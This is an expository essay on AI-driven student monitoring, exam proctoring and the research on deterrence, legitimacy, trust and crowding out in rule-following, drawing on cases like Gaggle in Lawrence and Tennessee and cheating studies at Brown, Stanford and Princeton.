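# Surveillance and legitimacy as bases of AI authority over people: the evidence from schools

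## What does it mean for an AI system to hold authority over a student?

Lurye's Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025), reports that thousands of school districts in the United States use software that scans what students write, search for and store on school accounts. This student monitoring software flags some of the material for attention. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) attributes much of the demand to a rise in youth suicide and a shortage of school psychologists and counselors. Schools and universities also supervise remote exams by webcam, microphone or screen recording (online proctoring) and use programs that estimate whether a chatbot wrote an essay. A flag from any of these can lead to a talk with a counselor, a charge of cheating, a suspension or a visit from the police. These systems are all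 *AI supervisors*, AI systems that watch, instruct, judge or discipline people on behalf of an institution.

A student may follow the rules under an AI supervisor because the system would probably catch a violation, or because the student accepts that the school has a right to set the rules and check that students follow them. The two kinds of student look the same from outside until the scanning stops, or until the software makes a mistake and they have to decide whether to put up with it.

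### Power, authority and legitimacy

In Lawrence, Kansas, a monitoring program called Gaggle flagged the work of students in a photography class for nudity, and the photographs automatically disappeared from the students' online folders. School officials called the students to the principal's office. Some students had kept copies, which showed that the alert was a false alarm.

The deletion was an exercise of power, the capacity to affect what people do or what happens to them, and it took effect whether or not anyone accepted it. Authority is power to direct others that someone claims as a right or that others accept as one. The school claimed authority when it summoned the students, and the students complied by coming. Compliance means doing what a rule or an instruction requires, whatever the reason. The students may have respected the principal, feared worse trouble or not thought about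 it. Coming did not commit them to accepting the whole arrangement, because a student can accept that a principal may ask questions and still deny that a program may delete coursework.

Calling an authority legitimate can mean that people believe it is entitled to direct them and that they ought to obey it (perceived legitimacy), or that it actually is entitled to direct them, whatever they believe (rightful legitimacy). Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes perceived legitimacy as essentially a matter of belief and trust. He illustrates rightful legitimacy with the biblical instruction to give Caesar what is Caesar's. The duty to pay, he writes, rests on an unspoken judgment that Caesar is not a robber. Philosophers have tried to ground such a duty in consent, in fairness or in the service that rulers provide. A school's monitoring system can have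 one kind of legitimacy without the other. Students might accept a system because the school has told them, falsely, that a counselor reads every alert. They might also resent a careful, well-run system that the school is entitled to use. Surveys and experiments can measure only perceived legitimacy.

Surveillance is the systematic watching or recording of people in order to influence or judge what they do. When it works by making punishment likely, it produces deterrence, meaning people comply because of how likely they think they are to be caught and how bad they expect the consequences to be. Procedural justice is fairness in how an authority makes its decisions. A fair authority hears the person, stays neutral, shows respect and acts from motives people can trust. Engel, drawing on the psychologist Tom Tyler, argues that the most important source of compliance with almost any legal rule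 is how people feel officials and courts have treated them. This strong claim is about citizens and the law, so it does not carry over to pupils and software without further evidence.

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or conduct because someone may be watching or may punish them. It differs from compliance because no rule requires them to hold back. One Lawrence student told Lurye that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". A student who heard this and then avoided those words in an email to a counselor would be holding back without having been told to.

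### Four reasons to follow a rule

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, sort the reasons for following a rule into four and write conformity as a function of them:

C = f(R, I, S, P)

In the CRISP framework, C is conformity with the rule. R is intrinsic respect for rules, which leads a person to follow a rule regardless of personal disadvantage or what others do or think. I is extrinsic incentives, such as fines, rewards or the effort of following the rule. S is social expectations, or beliefs about how many others follow the rule and how many would disapprove of breaking it. P is social preferences, or concern for the people whom breaking the rule would harm.

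The experiments included 14,034 people, most of them American online workers. In the basic version, each participant worked alone and anonymously, moving a circle across a screen past a traffic light. Participants began with 20 money units, worth one dollar, and lost one unit every second. The instructions gave the rule as waiting for green, which took 12 seconds, but there was no penalty for going early. Waiting cost participants about half their money and helped nobody, yet 70% waited. Among those who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost them, 58% waited.

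Further experiments separated the motives for waiting at the light. Gächter and colleagues asked people whether they would wait if hardly anyone else did, if about half did, and so on up to nearly everyone. Some 23% would wait in every case, which the researchers take as a lower bound on respect for rules. Waiting was 23 percentage points higher when nearly everyone else waited than when hardly anyone did. It rose by 7 points when jumping the light also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Adding a 10% chance of losing all one's earnings for jumping the light then made almost no difference, while a 90% chance raised waiting by 16 points.

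Monitoring acts through I because it raises the chance that a breach brings a penalty. CRISP has no separate term for legitimacy, so a belief in the school's right to make rules would have to act mainly through R, when the student feels bound by the rule, or S, when the student expects classmates and teachers to disapprove of a breach. The channels may also interfere with one another through crowding out, in which outside control weakens a person's own reasons to comply, so that a rise in I lowers R or S.

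Respect for rules as such is a third explanation for compliance, besides surveillance and legitimacy. Some people wait at a red light because it is red, even if there is no camera and they have no opinion about who installed the light. If students behaved well for this reason, their school could wrongly credit its software or wrongly conclude that the students had endorsed it.

The traffic-light data do not fully separate this third explanation from legitimacy. The University of Amsterdam's announcement of the study, *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), quoted Molleman, one of the researchers, on people's "sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules". But the experiments measured whether people would wait regardless of what others did or thought, not whether they believed the person who set the rule was entitled to set it. Gächter and colleagues acknowledge that they used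 the experimenter's authority to set the rule, so some participants may have waited out of deference to a researcher. A cleaner test keeps the rule fixed and changes its source. Suri, Gächter and Kube's *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (2026) did this by attributing the same arbitrary rule to either ChatGPT or a person.

Applying these percentages to schools also requires care, because Gächter and colleagues collected their online data between 2014 and 2018 from adults with an average age of about 35 who had only cents at stake. They do cite a replication in Berlin in which 52.7% of participants aged 10 to 20 followed the rule, a little lower than the adult figures.

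### A worked example

Suppose breaking a rule, say by copying an answer, is worth 10 to a student and the penalty is worth minus 30. These numbers are invented and their units are arbitrary. Suppose also that copying harms nobody, so P drops out, and that R and S together are worth M. A student who weighs average outcomes will comply when the size of the expected penalty plus M is at least as large as the gain.

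| Chance of being caught | Expected penalty | M needed for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 |
| 33.3% | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |

At a 20% chance of being caught, copying still has a net benefit of 4, so only felt obligation or social expectation worth 4 or more keeps the student honest. At 50%, the penalty alone is enough. A school that scans this thoroughly will record the same good behavior from a student with an M of 0 and one with an M of 12. If the school switches the software off, only the first student copies.

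False alarms weaken the incentive not to copy. Suppose an honest student faces a 10% chance of the same penalty by mistake, an expected penalty of 3. With a 20% chance of being caught, the extra expected penalty for copying falls from 6 to 3, and M has to reach 7 instead of 4. Deterrence depends on the difference between the expected penalties for guilty and innocent students, so a program that flags more students of both kinds can weaken it.

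The traffic-light results partly fit this arithmetic. With a 10% chance of punishment, jumping the light still paid more than waiting, and behavior hardly changed. A 90% chance made waiting pay more and changed behavior a good deal. But most people waited even before there was any punishment, and about 22% still jumped the light when the chance was 90%.

A person who takes a rule seriously may also not decide by adding up reasons. Hoeft (2025) contrasts the economist's weighing with the view of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom people weigh all their reasons in this way only where no legal norm applies. On Raz's view, a norm excludes some reasons from consideration. A student who thinks like this would not start copying if the gain rose from 10 to 20, whereas a student with an M of 4 would. The drop from 70% to 58% when participants first had to work out the cost of waiting suggests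 that a fair number of people do weigh their reasons when prompted.

### How much the system decides

Schools can delegate more or less of a decision to software. A program can flag material for someone else to judge. It can accuse a named student, as happens when a teacher passes on a cheating detector's score as a finding. It can also recommend a sanction for a person to approve, or impose the sanction itself.

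Companies mostly sell monitoring software as a flagging tool. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) searched procurement records and a directory of educational technology and found 14 companies that link monitoring to individual students. They coded what each company said on its website between February and June 2024. Twelve of the 14 (86%) reported watching students around the clock, ten (71%) reported using AI to flag activity, and six (43%) reported having people review the automated alerts. Four gave individual students "wellness" or "risk" scores, which come closer to a recommendation than a single flag does. Two said they contact the police themselves after hours when they think it necessary.

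These figures count companies, not students, and they depend on marketing material. At least one entry looks wrong, since O'Daffer and colleagues code Gaggle as having no human review team, but Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* advertises human review of every alert. Counting Gaggle would bring the share with human review to seven of 14 companies. Human review can also be optional. According to Lightspeed Systems' *10 Things Parents Need to Know About Student Safety Monitoring*, the company's reviewers see a flag only if the district has enabled human review.

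The distinction between flagging content and imposing consequences is less clear than the product descriptions suggest. The Lawrence photographs disappeared before any school employee had judged them. *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2025) describes a lawsuit in which Lawrence students allege that Gaggle also intercepted students' messages seeking help before teachers or counselors could read them. If so, the software imposed a consequence without first making an accusation or a recommendation.

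A message sent by a student in Tennessee shows where people still make the decisions. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School was talking with friends on a chat function tied to her school email. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and when one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered with a joke about killing Mexicans. The school used Gaggle, which checks students' text against a list of blocked words, including references to violence, according to *Beyond the Classroom* in the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property.

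Gaggle says that a human reviewer then checks each flagged message and can discard it, and that less than 3% of AI-flagged content becomes an alert. According to a Gaggle information sheet, a student gets an email warning for a minor "violation", and administrators receive a copy only after several warnings. An accusation can therefore reach a student before anyone at the school knows of it. The sheet says Gaggle emails the school's contacts about questionable content and telephones about the most serious cases.

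The school then has to decide what the alert means. By Lurye's count, officials in Lawrence judged almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 alerts over ten months to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. If Lawrence is typical, at most about one in a hundred items the AI flags contains something a school thinks is worth acting on. People remove nearly all the errors, so the outcome depends heavily on who they are and how closely they read.

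A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police at once, so the school could decide only whether a bad joke counted as a threat. Police arrested the girl that morning. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, ordered a psychological assessment and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days. Her mother blamed technology that picks up words without their context. Gaggle's chief executive blamed the school, and told Lurye he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment".

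Researchers who interviewed school staff reported in a 2024 Time essay that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the local police on weekends and holidays, when no employee is there to read them. Even ordinary alerts can lead to involuntary hospitalization. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 of these cases, about one in seven, ended that way.

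The number of people who review a flag before it affects a student therefore depends partly on which product a district buys. By June 2026 the Lawrence district had stopped using Gaggle and signed a contract with ManagedMethods, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees*. O'Daffer and colleagues had found AI flagging described on the ManagedMethods website but no mention of a human review team. The school board did not vote on the change.

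## Does watching students make them follow the rules?

Exams are a good place to look for an answer, because the rules are plain, the stakes are real and cheating can leave traces in the answers. In the spring of 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave a take-home exam for the first time in his 34 years there, to spare his students the strain of a classroom after a mass shooting on campus in December. The exam was closed-book, and the students signed a pledge of academic integrity. Svrluga reported in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (2026), for the Washington Post, that the average score was 96, compared with averages from the 60s to the 80s in earlier years. Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, adds that 40 of the 86 students scored 100 on an exam Serrano had made harder than usual. When his graders ran the questions through ChatGPT,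 it gave a convoluted argument for a problem with a short, direct proof, and the same argument appeared in dozens of the students' papers.

Serrano moved the final exam into a classroom. Fifty-nine students took it, 19 of them failed, and the average was 48.6. The other 27 had dropped the course, though the website Aftermath (2026) reports that 18 had dropped it and nine skipped the final. Twenty-two of those 27 had scored 100 on the take-home exam. The figures come from Serrano himself, and Brown was still looking into the matter in July.

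### The case for watching

Signing a pledge did not keep this class to the rules, and a proctor would probably have worked better. This can be true even if most students are honest. Chatbots have made cheating much easier, so a class that was honest enough without a proctor ten years ago may not be now. Students who follow the rules are at a disadvantage, because an honest 75 looks poor beside a classmate's 100 obtained by cheating, and some of them will start cheating to keep up.

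In the traffic-light experiments, people were more willing to wait when most others waited too. If students respond to each other in the same way, a proctor deters those tempted to cheat and also gives the others reason to expect their classmates to be honest.

Students seem to expect more cheating where there is less supervision. Walsh, Lichti and colleagues (2021), in *Why and how science students in the United States think their peers*, surveyed 299 students at 31 American institutions in the first pandemic semester. About 81% thought cheating was more common in online classes than in face-to-face ones. About 84% said their friends and classmates were rarely willing to cheat face to face, but only 54% said so of online classes. Of the 197 students who explained why they thought cheating was more common online, 39% mentioned the lack of a proctor or monitoring. These students were guessing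 about their peers in a semester when much else had changed, so the figures don't show how many people actually cheated.

### What a gap in scores measures

It is tempting to read the fall from 96 to 48.6 as the amount of cheating at Brown. A gap between an unsupervised exam and a supervised one has several ingredients, though, which can be written as

D = s × g + e

The average score may be higher on an unsupervised exam than on a supervised one because some students cheat, or because the exams differ in other ways, such as the questions, the time allowed, access to notes and how nervous students are. Cheating raises the average by the share of students who cheat multiplied by the average number of points a cheater gains. A hypothetical gap of 6 points could mean that 30% of students cheated and gained 20 points each. It could also mean that 10% cheated and gained 20 points each, while working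 at home added 4 points to everyone's score. Instructors often set harder questions for take-home exams, which lowers scores and can hide cheating entirely.

At Brown the two exams had different questions and partly different students. If all 27 students who left had taken the midterm, 81% of them had perfect scores on it, compared with 31% (18 of 59) of those who stayed. The group that took the final was therefore probably more honest than the original class. On the other hand, anyone who had used a chatbot for the midterm had also skipped the studying, so on the final they would have lacked both the chatbot's help and the knowledge they would have gained by studying.

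The class was unusually large, with about triple the normal enrollment, and Serrano wondered afterwards whether the promise of take-home exams in the syllabus had drawn people in. The share of students who cheated, whatever it was, is therefore not a good estimate for other courses.

The copied proof and the pattern of who left are both better evidence than the gap. But Serrano could not tell from either which individuals had cheated, and he voided the midterm for everyone, including the student who scored 95 on both exams.

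### Cameras in Romania, unique tests in Indonesia

Two governments have phased in new ways of supervising national exams, which lets researchers compare places that had the new system with places that did not yet have it. Neither system relied on AI, and both were responses to cheating on a scale few universities have seen.

Fraud in Romania's Baccalaureate, the exam at the end of high school, peaked in 2010. Anticorruption prosecutors revealed that public school teachers had been distributing batches of identical answers. From 2011 a national campaign raised the threat of punishment for teachers and students who gave or took bribes, and put closed-circuit cameras in the exam centers. Some counties installed the cameras in 2011 and the rest in 2012. In *Fighting Corruption in Education*, Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2017) studied students who sat the exam between 2009 and 2012, using their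 marks in written Romanian and whether they passed.

In 2011 all the counties faced the threats but only some had cameras. If results changed more in the camera counties than elsewhere, the cameras are the likely reason, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by similar amounts. Borcan and colleagues conclude that the campaign reduced corruption and that monitoring made the threats of punishment more effective. Deterrence theory predicts this, since a severe penalty deters little when the chance of getting caught is close to zero.

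No county had cameras without the threats, so the staggered start cannot isolate the effect of cameras. It also cannot separate students' behavior from that of their teachers, who took part in the fraud and were on camera too. Reducing the fraud widened the gap between the scores of poor students and the rest, which the researchers call worrisome.

Indonesia took a different approach, moving its national exams for grades 9 and 12 onto computers from 2015. Teachers and students in many schools had been sharing answer sheets and helping each other during the exams, and everyone up to the bureaucrats benefited from high marks. The computers draw questions from a server and give each student a different version of the test, so a shared answer sheet is useless, as one of the researchers explained in a post for SMERU (2020), an Indonesian research institute.

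*Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* (2024), by Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, estimates the effect of computer-based exams from their gradual introduction between 2015 and 2019. Test scores fell by 0.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that is like moving a student from the 50th percentile to about the 31st. An earlier working paper from the project, *From Cheating to Learning*, reports a larger drop in schools whose answer patterns had already suggested cheating. Children's difficulty with an unfamiliar format could explain part of the overall fall, but a general difficulty with computers would not explain why it was larger in those schools.

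The working paper estimated that the average scores of junior secondary schools fell by 0.4 standard deviations overall, and found that they rebounded within two years. The paper's title suggests a hopeful explanation, that schools turned to teaching once cheating was no longer worthwhile. Familiarity with the computers would also produce a rebound.

The Indonesian reform stopped cheating mainly by using technology to remove the opportunity, rather than through surveillance. The answers to someone else's test don't help a student, so there is nothing to gain from copying them. In the earlier worked example, the gain of 10 would fall to zero, and students would be honest without any felt obligation or social expectation. A school may therefore get honest exam results without persuading or frightening anybody, but it won't learn whether its students accept the rules.

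### Experiments with proctors and warnings

In *Online Academic Cheating in Young Children and its Prevention* (2026), Onishi and Kanakogi came closer to isolating the effect of a watcher. They gave each of the five-year-olds they tested in Osaka a short test with four easy questions and one that was nearly impossible in the time. An instructor placed the answer sheet on a side table 60 centimeters away, told the child not to peek and left. For 37 children, a proctor stayed in the room. For another 37, the proctor watched over Zoom on a tablet and could see the child's face and chest but not the answer sheet. A hidden camera recorded who looked at the sheet and copied from it.

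Three of the 37 children with a proctor in the room cheated (8.1%), compared with 13 of the 37 with a proctor on screen (35.1%). Nobody had threatened to punish the children for peeking, so watching had an effect without any explicit penalty, although a five-year-old may well expect an adult to be cross. The researchers estimated that the odds of cheating were about six times higher with the proctor on screen, but because there were so few children, the plausible range runs from just under two to almost 29 times.

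Before the test, the instructor held a stuffed toy in different places and asked the children whether the proctor could see it. In the online group, 92% knew that she could not see the place where the answer sheet would lie. Among children who judged that spot correctly, 38% cheated online and 10% in person. But 78% of the online group wrongly believed that she could see the middle of the table. A camera can evidently deter people in places it does not cover, as long as they misjudge its view.

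In a second study, Onishi and Kanakogi kept the online proctor and added a small picture to the screen. Five of 37 children (13.5%) cheated when the picture was live video of themselves, compared with 12 of 37 (32.4%) when it was a cartoon character. The researchers attribute the difference to self-awareness. They argue that children who see themselves notice when what they are doing conflicts with what they think is right. If so, a camera can work partly by reminding people of their own standards.

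The evidence for this is weaker. The overall difference among the three online groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so the researchers relied on two planned comparisons, each a one-sided test. The instructor also introduced the live video with the words "This is how she sees you", which may have reminded the children of the proctor as much as of themselves.

Adult students face larger stakes than children and know more about cameras. Onishi and Kanakogi cite work by Becker and colleagues in which exams with an online proctor had higher rates of cheating incidents than exams with a proctor in the room. This is consistent with the children's results and suggests that a webcam may not be an adequate replacement for a person.

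Threats without extra watching did less. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Can Priming Legal Consequences and the Concept of Honesty Decrease Cheating*, ran two experiments during real exams at a Chinese university, with first-year students from a program where students were known for breaking exam rules. Every exam room had a camera, and before the first experiment the university told students about the cameras and warned that they could get caught. Students in eight classes then read and signed a handout on the legal penalties for cheating, while students in nine other classes signed an ordinary attendance form. Coders who watched the recordings judged that 95 of the 185 students with the handout had cheated (51%), compared with 106 of the 217 without it (49%).

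The second experiment replaced the legal handout with a statement about honesty for students to sign. The coders counted 86 cheats among the 171 students who signed it and 86 among the 168 who did not, again about half of each group.

Neither the reminder of punishment nor the appeal to honesty had a visible effect. The experiments would have missed a modest effect, because by the researchers' calculations each could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 18 to 20 percentage points. The true precision is lower still, since the researchers assigned whole classes to each condition but analyzed the students as if each had been assigned separately. They also acknowledge that students may have only skimmed the legal text. With those limits, the results fit the Romanian ones. A warning about the penalty changes little if students already think they know their chances of getting caught.

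### Being watched and getting caught

The Chinese study also gives evidence on whether watching students identifies the cheats. Deterrence depends on what students believe about the watcher, but to accuse a student fairly, the watcher must be able to establish that the student cheated. Wu and colleagues had two trained coders review each recording. The coders had a list of cheating techniques and could replay the video, yet their judgments correlated at only about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

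The researchers then asked whichever coder had found fewer cheats to look again, which tends to raise the count, so the finding that half the students cheated in front of cameras is shaky. If trained viewers cannot agree on who is cheating in a recording, a program that scores webcam footage has no firm standard to learn from, and a proctor glancing around a hall has less evidence than the coders did.

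Students who break AI rules outside the exam hall seem to have little chance of being caught. *The Graduating Class of 2026* (Lemann and Ory, 2026) reports the Harvard Crimson's survey of that year's seniors. Of 1,714 seniors, 680 responded (Robinson, Kettles and colleagues, 2026). A third said they had used AI on an assignment against the instructor's rules. Of these, 93% said nobody had discovered it, 4.5% said someone had noticed but taken no action, and 2.6% said they had been disciplined, which is about six people if every respondent answered.

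The 2.6% covers a student's whole time at college, so the risk on any one assignment is smaller. Even at 2.6%, the penalty alone would deter a student only if it were about 38 times as large as the gain. Yet two-thirds of the respondents did not report breaking the rules in this way. Some did not want to use AI or had instructors who allowed it, but fear of discipline seems unlikely to have kept the rest honest.

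Cheating also varied by type of work. A quarter of the seniors reported cheating. Of those, nearly 93% had cheated on homework or problem sets, about 64% on take-home work, and fewer than a quarter on a live exam. Deterrence could explain this pattern, but homework also offers many more chances to cheat.

The quarter who admitted to cheating is down from 30% a year earlier, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Graduating Class of 2025*, and from 47% in the class of 2024. (Gioino's article gives the 47% as the latest figure.) Over the same period, the share who used AI against the rules barely changed. In 2026 it was larger than the share who admitted to any cheating, so some students who broke an instructor's rule did not think of it as cheating.

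The interviews in *Wording Matters* (2026), by Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues, help to explain this. The researchers collected AI policies from 101 American universities and interviewed 20 students and 20 teachers about the rules. Students linked their compliance to the consequences they expected and the likelihood of enforcement. One recalled a course that banned AI with no apparent way to enforce the ban. Another said students would not follow a complete ban, and described classmates who used AI, went unpunished and earned higher grades. A third assumed that instructors might be running detection software, without knowing whether any did, so the software can have some deterrent effect even where nobody uses it.

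But expecting punishment did not always make students comply. When students thought that admitting to AI use would hurt their grades, some hid it. "I pretend that I generate everything by myself," one said. Rules that warned of penalties or called undisclosed AI use dishonest made students more anxious about admitting it. Students were more accepting of rules that held them responsible for errors in whatever they submitted, AI-written or not. One student used AI in a course that prohibited it but never pasted in its text, and considered the work "still all my own". Mehreen and colleagues read this as a mismatch between the student's judgment and the policy, which better enforcement alone would not remove.

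A sample of twenty volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but their teachers' accounts suggest why enforcement seemed weak. Several teachers doubted that detection software was accurate enough to support an accusation, and one called the arrangement "a trust situation".

### Honor codes bring back the proctor

Some universities long ran exams on trust. Under Stanford's Honor Code, which students wrote in 1921, instructors were not to take unusual precautions against cheating, so they could not use proctors. The code still relied on surveillance, but by students, who were supposed to hold each other to account. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026), students reported two of the 136 violations the university recorded in 2018–19, and none of the 393 it recorded in 2020–21, during the pandemic. Brian Conrad, a mathematics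 professor, told the paper that the system had rested on "this idea that students would rat each other out", and that this had been broken for a long time.

In April 2026 Stanford's Faculty Senate voted unanimously to permit proctors at in-person exams. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, who co-chaired the working group behind the change, argued that students had to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their peers, which she called "an unsustainable moral burden". One student in the trial before the vote said proctoring felt more like a level playing field. According to Stanford University's *Updates to Stanford's Policy on Proctoring*, instructors may use proctors from September 2026 but do not have to.

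Stanford University planned the trial partly to find out whether proctoring reduces cheating. According to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026), the case made to the senate relied on feedback instead. Instructors reported clearer standards and less frustration among students, and more students had come to favor proctoring. This is evidence that students accept proctors, which matters for perceived legitimacy, but it doesn't show whether they cheat less.

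Princeton went further and made supervision compulsory. Its honor code, which dates from 1893, requires students to write a pledge on each exam and to report suspected violations. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations*, the proposal by Jarrett and Gordin (2026), explains why the duty to report had stopped working. A student can now consult AI on a small device that neighbors hardly notice. Those who do notice often report anonymously because they fear being shamed on social media, and the student-run Honor Committee then struggles to follow up. The faculty approved the change almost unanimously on May 11 (Bonette, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*, 2026), and it took effect on July 1.

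The Princeton plan separates watching from judging. Instructors observe the exam without interfering, write down anything suspicious and report it to the Honor Committee, which weighs their testimony by the same standards as any other witness's. The pledge, the hearing and the right of appeal do not change. Jarrett and Gordin expect the plan to deter cheating significantly, though not to end it, and they hope that an extra witness will reduce both false alarms and missed cases.

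Not every college has followed. A proposal for proctoring across Middlebury College in Vermont failed in December 2025, according to AACRAO, the American association of registrars and admissions officers, although the college's economics department has used proctors since 2014. At Princeton, a student government survey found that a majority favored proctors or did not mind them. A sizeable minority objected that students should behave honorably without proctors and that the faculty should trust them to do so. If those students are right about their own motives, a proctor does not make them more honest and may make them less honest by crowding out those motives.

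## When does watching people make them less honest or less willing?

The Princeton students who objected to proctors worried about crowding out. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with games, children's activities and small sums of money.

### How control can weaken honesty

A student might choose not to copy because she thinks copying is wrong and because she believes her teacher trusts her. If her school then starts recording her screen during tests, she may conclude that the school expects her to cheat. If she was honest partly to live up to her teacher's trust, she then loses that part of her motive.

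The recording also gives the student a new reason to be honest, since she would probably get caught. People who have two good reasons for doing something cannot easily tell which one motivates them, so she may come to think she is honest because of the software. Psychologists call this effect overjustification. Her behavior may look perfect while the recording continues, but when it stops, she no longer fears getting caught and her own conviction is weaker than before.

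Vansteenkiste, Lens and Deci, writing in the tradition of self-determination theory, report that controlling settings weaken the motivation people regard as their own and strengthen motivation that comes from pressure. Economists were slower to accept this because incentives so often work. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole accept that they do and try to work out when to use them with caution. They mention Akerlof and Dickens's suggestion that stiffer penalties could backfire by undermining people's "internal justification" for obeying the law.

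Control may also change what students believe about each other. Garshi, Jakobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Smart technology in the classroom*, relay an argument that metal detectors in American schools remind students that classmates may be carrying weapons, so frightened students may try to defend themselves and cause more violence. In the CRISP framework, this would work through S, the expectation that others follow the rule. An exam proctor's presence could also lower S, by suggesting that many classmates cheat. Garshi and colleagues examined 99 articles in detail and found that researchers had given comparatively little attention to the harms of constant monitoring. They suspected that children who wear tracking devices do worse at school, but could not confirm it from the literature.

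### When the total falls

In the earlier worked example, copying was worth 10 to a student, the penalty was 30, and M stood for the felt obligation and social expectation that favored honesty. M stayed the same whatever the school did. Suppose instead that monitoring raises the chance of being caught by q and lowers M by L. The student's total reason to comply then changes by

30 × q − L

It falls whenever L is larger than 30 × q. Monitoring that raises the chance of being caught from 0% to 20% adds an expected penalty of 6, so it does more harm than good if it reduces M by more than 6. Suppose a student starts with an M of 12 and any monitoring, however weak or strong, reduces it by 9.

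| Situation | Expected penalty | M | Total | Does the student copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0 | 12 | 12 | No |
| 20% chance of being caught | 6 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| 50% chance of being caught | 15 | 3 | 18 | No |
| Monitoring switched off again | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

This honest student starts cheating under light monitoring but stays honest under heavy monitoring for as long as it lasts. The last row assumes that M doesn't recover.

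The effect on a class depends on how M varies among its students. Without monitoring, every student with an M of at least 10 is honest. If light monitoring lowers M by 9, only students who started with at least 13 stay honest, so those between 10 and 13 begin to copy and nobody stops. If it lowers M by only 3, students who started between 7 and 10 become honest. The school would see less cheating and could reasonably call the software a success. But if it then switched the software off and M stayed 3 lower, students who started between 10 and 13 would copy, although they were honest before the school started watching them.

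False alarms make monitoring more likely to backfire. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of being punished by mistake cut the extra expected penalty for copying from 6 to 3, so monitoring would now be counterproductive if it lowered M by more than 3. A student who has been wrongly accused has also probably lost more of M than one who has only been watched.

### Watched children and controlled workers

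In an experiment published in 1975, psychologists gave 80 children aged four and five a new activity to try. Some children expected the activity to win them a chance to play with very attractive toys, and others knew nothing about a reward. The psychologists also told some children in each group that a television camera would monitor them. Two weeks later, they discreetly measured the children's interest in the activity in their own classrooms. Children who had expected a reward showed less interest than those who had not, and children who had been under surveillance showed less than those who had not.

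The delay makes this a good test because the camera was gone by then and the children could do as they liked. But the experiment was small, and it measured how much children wanted to do something, not whether they followed a rule. Psychologists limited the overjustification hypothesis to activities that people already find at least somewhat interesting, and few students find it interesting to avoid copying. They may care about being honest, and surveillance could weaken that conviction in the same way, but the experiment did not test this. Its result applies more directly to software that watches students while they write or read, because schools hope students will keep writing and reading by choice.

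Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied a game in which an agent does work that benefits a principal. Before the agent decided how much to do, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the agent free. Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly to the minimum said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

A minimum also forces the laziest agents to do something, so its overall effect depends on how high it is. Kosfeld and Falk found that the principal's earnings neither rose nor fell steadily as control increased. For example, suppose that three agents would freely do 0, 20 and 40 units of work, an average of 20. If the principal imposes a minimum of 5, the two who would have done more resent it and cut their work to 10 and 20, and the average falls to about 12. With a minimum of 25, all three do 25, and the principal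 is better off than with no control, even if the agents resent it.

The principals in this game restricted what agents could do, but they did not watch them. Each principal also chose whether to control the agent, so the agent could easily take the decision personally. A university that puts proctors in every exam hall singles nobody out, so its students may have less reason to feel insulted. Economists who later studied the game treated the size of the hidden costs and the circumstances that produce them as open questions.

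### What being trusted does

If signs of distrust make people less willing, signs of trust might make them more honest. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* (Ścigała, Schild and Zettler, 2020), a study of 1,713 adults in the United Kingdom, appears to support this. The researchers matched each participant with a partner who had received £10 and passed on either all of it or only £1. They tripled the amount passed on, so the participant had either £30 or £3 to divide between the two of them.

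Participants rolled a die on an outside website, where the researchers could not see the result, and reported the number. The reported number decided how they split money with a partner. A one gave everything to the partner, a six gave everything to the participant, and the numbers in between divided the money. The researchers paid real bonuses to 50 pairs.

Honest reports of a die roll should average 3.5. The 852 participants who had received the full £10 reported an average of 3.51, and the 861 who had received £1 reported 3.95. If everyone who lied claimed a six, which is 2.5 above the honest average, about 18% of the £1 group would have lied.

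"Full trust" in this study meant that a partner had handed over all the money. Nobody watched the participants in either group, so the study did not compare trust with surveillance. The groups also differed in how fairly their partners had treated them. A partner who passed on £1 had kept £9, so even a participant who claimed a six ended up with £3 against the partner's £9. But claiming a six left a partner who had passed on all £10 with nothing. Ścigała and colleagues acknowledge that a dislike of unequal outcomes could explain some or all of the difference.

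Some participants also lied, which the average of 3.51 doesn't show. The researchers looked separately at the tenth of participants who had scored highest on honesty and humility in a personality questionnaire a week earlier. They estimated that 57% of these people in the full-trust group would report a six as a lower number (plausible range 22% to 86%). Those who lied seem to have done so to leave something for the partner who had trusted them.

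Ścigała and colleagues compare this to covering up for a friend who trusts you not to tell. An honor code that requires students to report each other creates the same conflict between a friend's trust and the university's.

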